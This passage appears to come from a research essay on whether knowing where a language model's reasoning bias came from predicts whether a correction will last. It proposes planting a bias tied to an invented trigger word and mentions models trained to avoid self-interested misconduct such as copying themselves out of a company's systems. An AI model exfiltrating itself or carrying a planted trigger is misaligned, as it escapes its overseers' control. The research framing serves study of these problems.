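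In their last experiment, models trained on one kind of response, then on the opposite kind until their behaviour matched its original level, and then on the first kind again. The longer the first stage, the faster the models relearned in the third. In Gemma-2-2B, the second stage had not erased the effects of the first. A model with no first stage gave the safe replies an average probability of about 25% per token. A model that had trained on those replies for 1,024 steps and then returned to its original rate of safe behaviour gave them about 35%. The gap appeared with all three random seeds and in tests with film reviews and harmful advice, and it generally grew with the length of the first stage.

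A simple pull towards pretraining does not explain this trace, because a model that had only returned to its pretrained behaviour would act the same however long it had spent away from it. *Alignment Dynamics* calls the effect rehearsal priming. The paper covers only supervised tuning on limited data and does not directly measure the forces in its equation.

A change to a model's weights can also remain after the behaviour it produced has gone. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), researchers edited the weights of five tuned models to weaken refusals or shorten answers, then trained the models on data including some examples that countered the edit. The old behaviour recovered, but the training had not reversed the edit.

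These results weaken both halves of the rule. A bias that tuning introduced may leave a trace in the model even after better tuning has stopped it from showing, and a few bad examples could then bring it back quickly. A correction that later training has undone may need only a little training to restore.

### How the rule fares against real corrections

The biases that Itzhak and colleagues studied survived ordinary instruction tuning, which was not designed to remove them. This is weak evidence about whether they would survive a targeted correction. A model can still show a framing effect after training on a million conversations about recipes and code, then lose it after training on a few thousand well-chosen examples about framing.

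Targeted corrections have often worked on biases that seem to come from pretraining. Gao and colleagues, who suggested that extrapolation bias comes from financial writing, brought it close to zero on number series for a few hundred dollars. Lampinen and colleagues found the content effect in base models, yet fine-tuning on invented words removed most of it from LLaMA-3 8B. In *Bridging Expectation Signals*, forecasting biases remained after fine-tuning, but that study used a smaller model and far fewer examples than Gao and colleagues did. The supposed origin is much the same in both studies, so it can't explain the different results.

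The evidence doesn't support the other half of the rule either. Gupta and colleagues first traced cue-following mainly to tuning, but steering corrected at most about a fifth of the switched answers, whereas consistency training almost eliminated the effect of a user's suggestion. The choice of fix mattered more than the bias's origin, and that origin came into doubt when base models turned out to follow cues in plain text.

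None of these corrections was tested after further training on unrelated material, so they show that a bias from pretraining can be corrected but not whether the correction would last.

### Origin, spread and coverage

The rule treats three questions as one: where a bias arose, how widely the model represents it, and how many of the situations where it appears the corrective examples cover. A few components may produce the bias, or it may depend on features that the model also uses for many other things. A correction taught through one prompt may leave the bias intact in essays, conversations and tables.

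| Bias | Likely origin | How widely the model represents it | What the training examples covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation in number series | Pretraining text, by conjecture | Unknown | One task and one prompt | Close to zero on new series |
| Content effect in syllogisms | Pretraining, since base models show it | Validity overlaps with plausibility, which many other tasks need | All 64 logical forms, with invented words | Mostly gone on real words |
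| Following a user's suggestion | Pretraining, brought out by tuning | Eight attention heads carry most of it in some models, but only on multiple-choice questions | One kind of cue in 64 paraphrases | Almost gone for that cue, weaker for most others |
| Favouring an option by its position | Disputed: tuning or the network's design | Unknown | Nothing, since the training concerned suggestions | No improvement |

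Knowing a bias's origin does not settle how widely it is spread through the network or what range of cases a fix covers. A bias from pretraining may sit in a few attention heads, where a narrow correction could reach most of it. Tuning may spread a bias across the network, particularly if the same examples also taught the model its general manner of answering. The developer alone decides the range of cases a fix covers, and can widen it without knowing the bias's origin.

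A developer may also mistake the effect of narrow training data for a sign that a bias has a deep origin. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on 5,000 questions about medical treatments to correct the framing effect, and the effect remains in questions about pensions. The company might conclude that the bias is too deep for fine-tuning to remove, when the training had covered only one subject.

Even within pretraining, what a model learns earlier isn't always more durable. *DETER* (2026) tested a way to suppress medical knowledge during pretraining. A model with about a billion parameters then needed some 2.1 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unsuppressed model, about 20 times as many as a model pretrained on filtered data needed. Suppression that began later in pretraining was harder to undo. In *Alignment Pretraining*, stories about well-behaved AI kept almost all of their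 effect when they appeared only in the last 1% of training. Both results concern knowledge or behaviour, not reasoning, so they are only indirect evidence about reasoning biases.

### The experiment nobody has run

The closest test so far comes from de la Fuente and Conmy. They took two versions of Qwen3-32B that another team had trained to reason from a philosophy of impermanence. That training was meant to reduce self-interested misconduct, such as the model copying itself out of a company's systems. One version had been trained only on example responses, while the other had been trained on documents about the philosophy before the example responses. The researchers then trained both on generic instructions paired with Qwen's own answers. At the worst point, the first version had lost 88% of the improvement and the second 39%.

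The result suggests that how a behaviour is installed affects how long it lasts, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the training stage. The second version had more training in total, in two formats, and its documents came after the original pretraining. Each version also went through the later training only once, and the behaviour was not a reasoning bias.

A decisive experiment would plant the same bias at different stages in otherwise identical models, apply the same fix, and then give every model the same further training. Belief bias itself would be a poor choice, because ordinary text already teaches it to every model. Researchers could instead invent a trigger, such as a fictional town, and write arguments that make a model more willing to call an argument valid when its conclusion mentions the town. The steps would be:

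1. Pretrain one model with these arguments mixed in throughout, and another on ordinary text.
2. Make three copies of the ordinary model. Add the arguments to one in the last 1% of pretraining and to another during instruction tuning, and never add them to the third.
3. Give all four models the same instruction tuning otherwise, and measure the bias. If its strength differs, adjust the number of arguments until it matches, and also report the results for equal numbers.
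4. Correct every model with the same examples. Use a narrow set with one prompt on some copies and a varied set on others.
5. Train all the copies on ordinary conversations and code, and measure the bias at regular intervals.
6. Show each copy a few hundred biased arguments and record how fast the bias returns. The model that never had the bias shows how fast a model learns it from nothing.

If a bias's origin predicts which fix will hold, the bias should return most strongly in the model that learned it throughout pretraining, whichever correction the researchers used. If the correction's coverage matters more, the narrow correction should wear off faster than the varied one, regardless of the stage at which the model learned the bias. If instruction tuning leaves a trace, the model that learned the bias during that stage should relearn it faster than the model that never had it.

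Only the first step requires full pretraining, so three repetitions would take six runs. At the model size used in *Alignment Pretraining* and the cost per run estimated earlier, those runs would cost $240,000 to $360,000. Smaller models would cost less, but they would need to be able to do the logic. Because the trigger is invented, success against the fictional town would not guarantee success against an ingrained habit, given what Jose and Stastny found about old associations.

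Researchers could first run an experiment that needs much less compute. They could train Gao and colleagues' corrected forecaster, or any of the other corrected models, on ordinary instructions for a few thousand steps and then repeat its original test.

### What to infer from a known origin

A developer who knows that a bias came from a tuning dataset should clean or rebalance that data before training the next model on it. This usually takes less work than correcting the bias afterwards, and it avoids leaving a trace of the bias in the model. The developer still has to correct the current model and check how easily a few bad examples revive the bias.

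A bias that originates in pretraining can be expected in every model built on the same base, including versions that other companies tune. But that origin doesn't justify giving up on fine-tuning or paying for new pretraining. A sensible first step is a modest correction with varied subjects, wordings and answer formats, which also limits the rebound.

If more tuning will follow, developers should mix the corrective examples with the new data. De la Fuente and Conmy found that adding generic examples after their behavioural training eroded the behaviour, while mixing the two from the start preserved both the behaviour and the model's general ability. Whatever the bias's origin, developers should also keep the corrective examples and repeat the bias tests after each round of tuning. If the bias returns, a short second round of training on the same examples may be enough.
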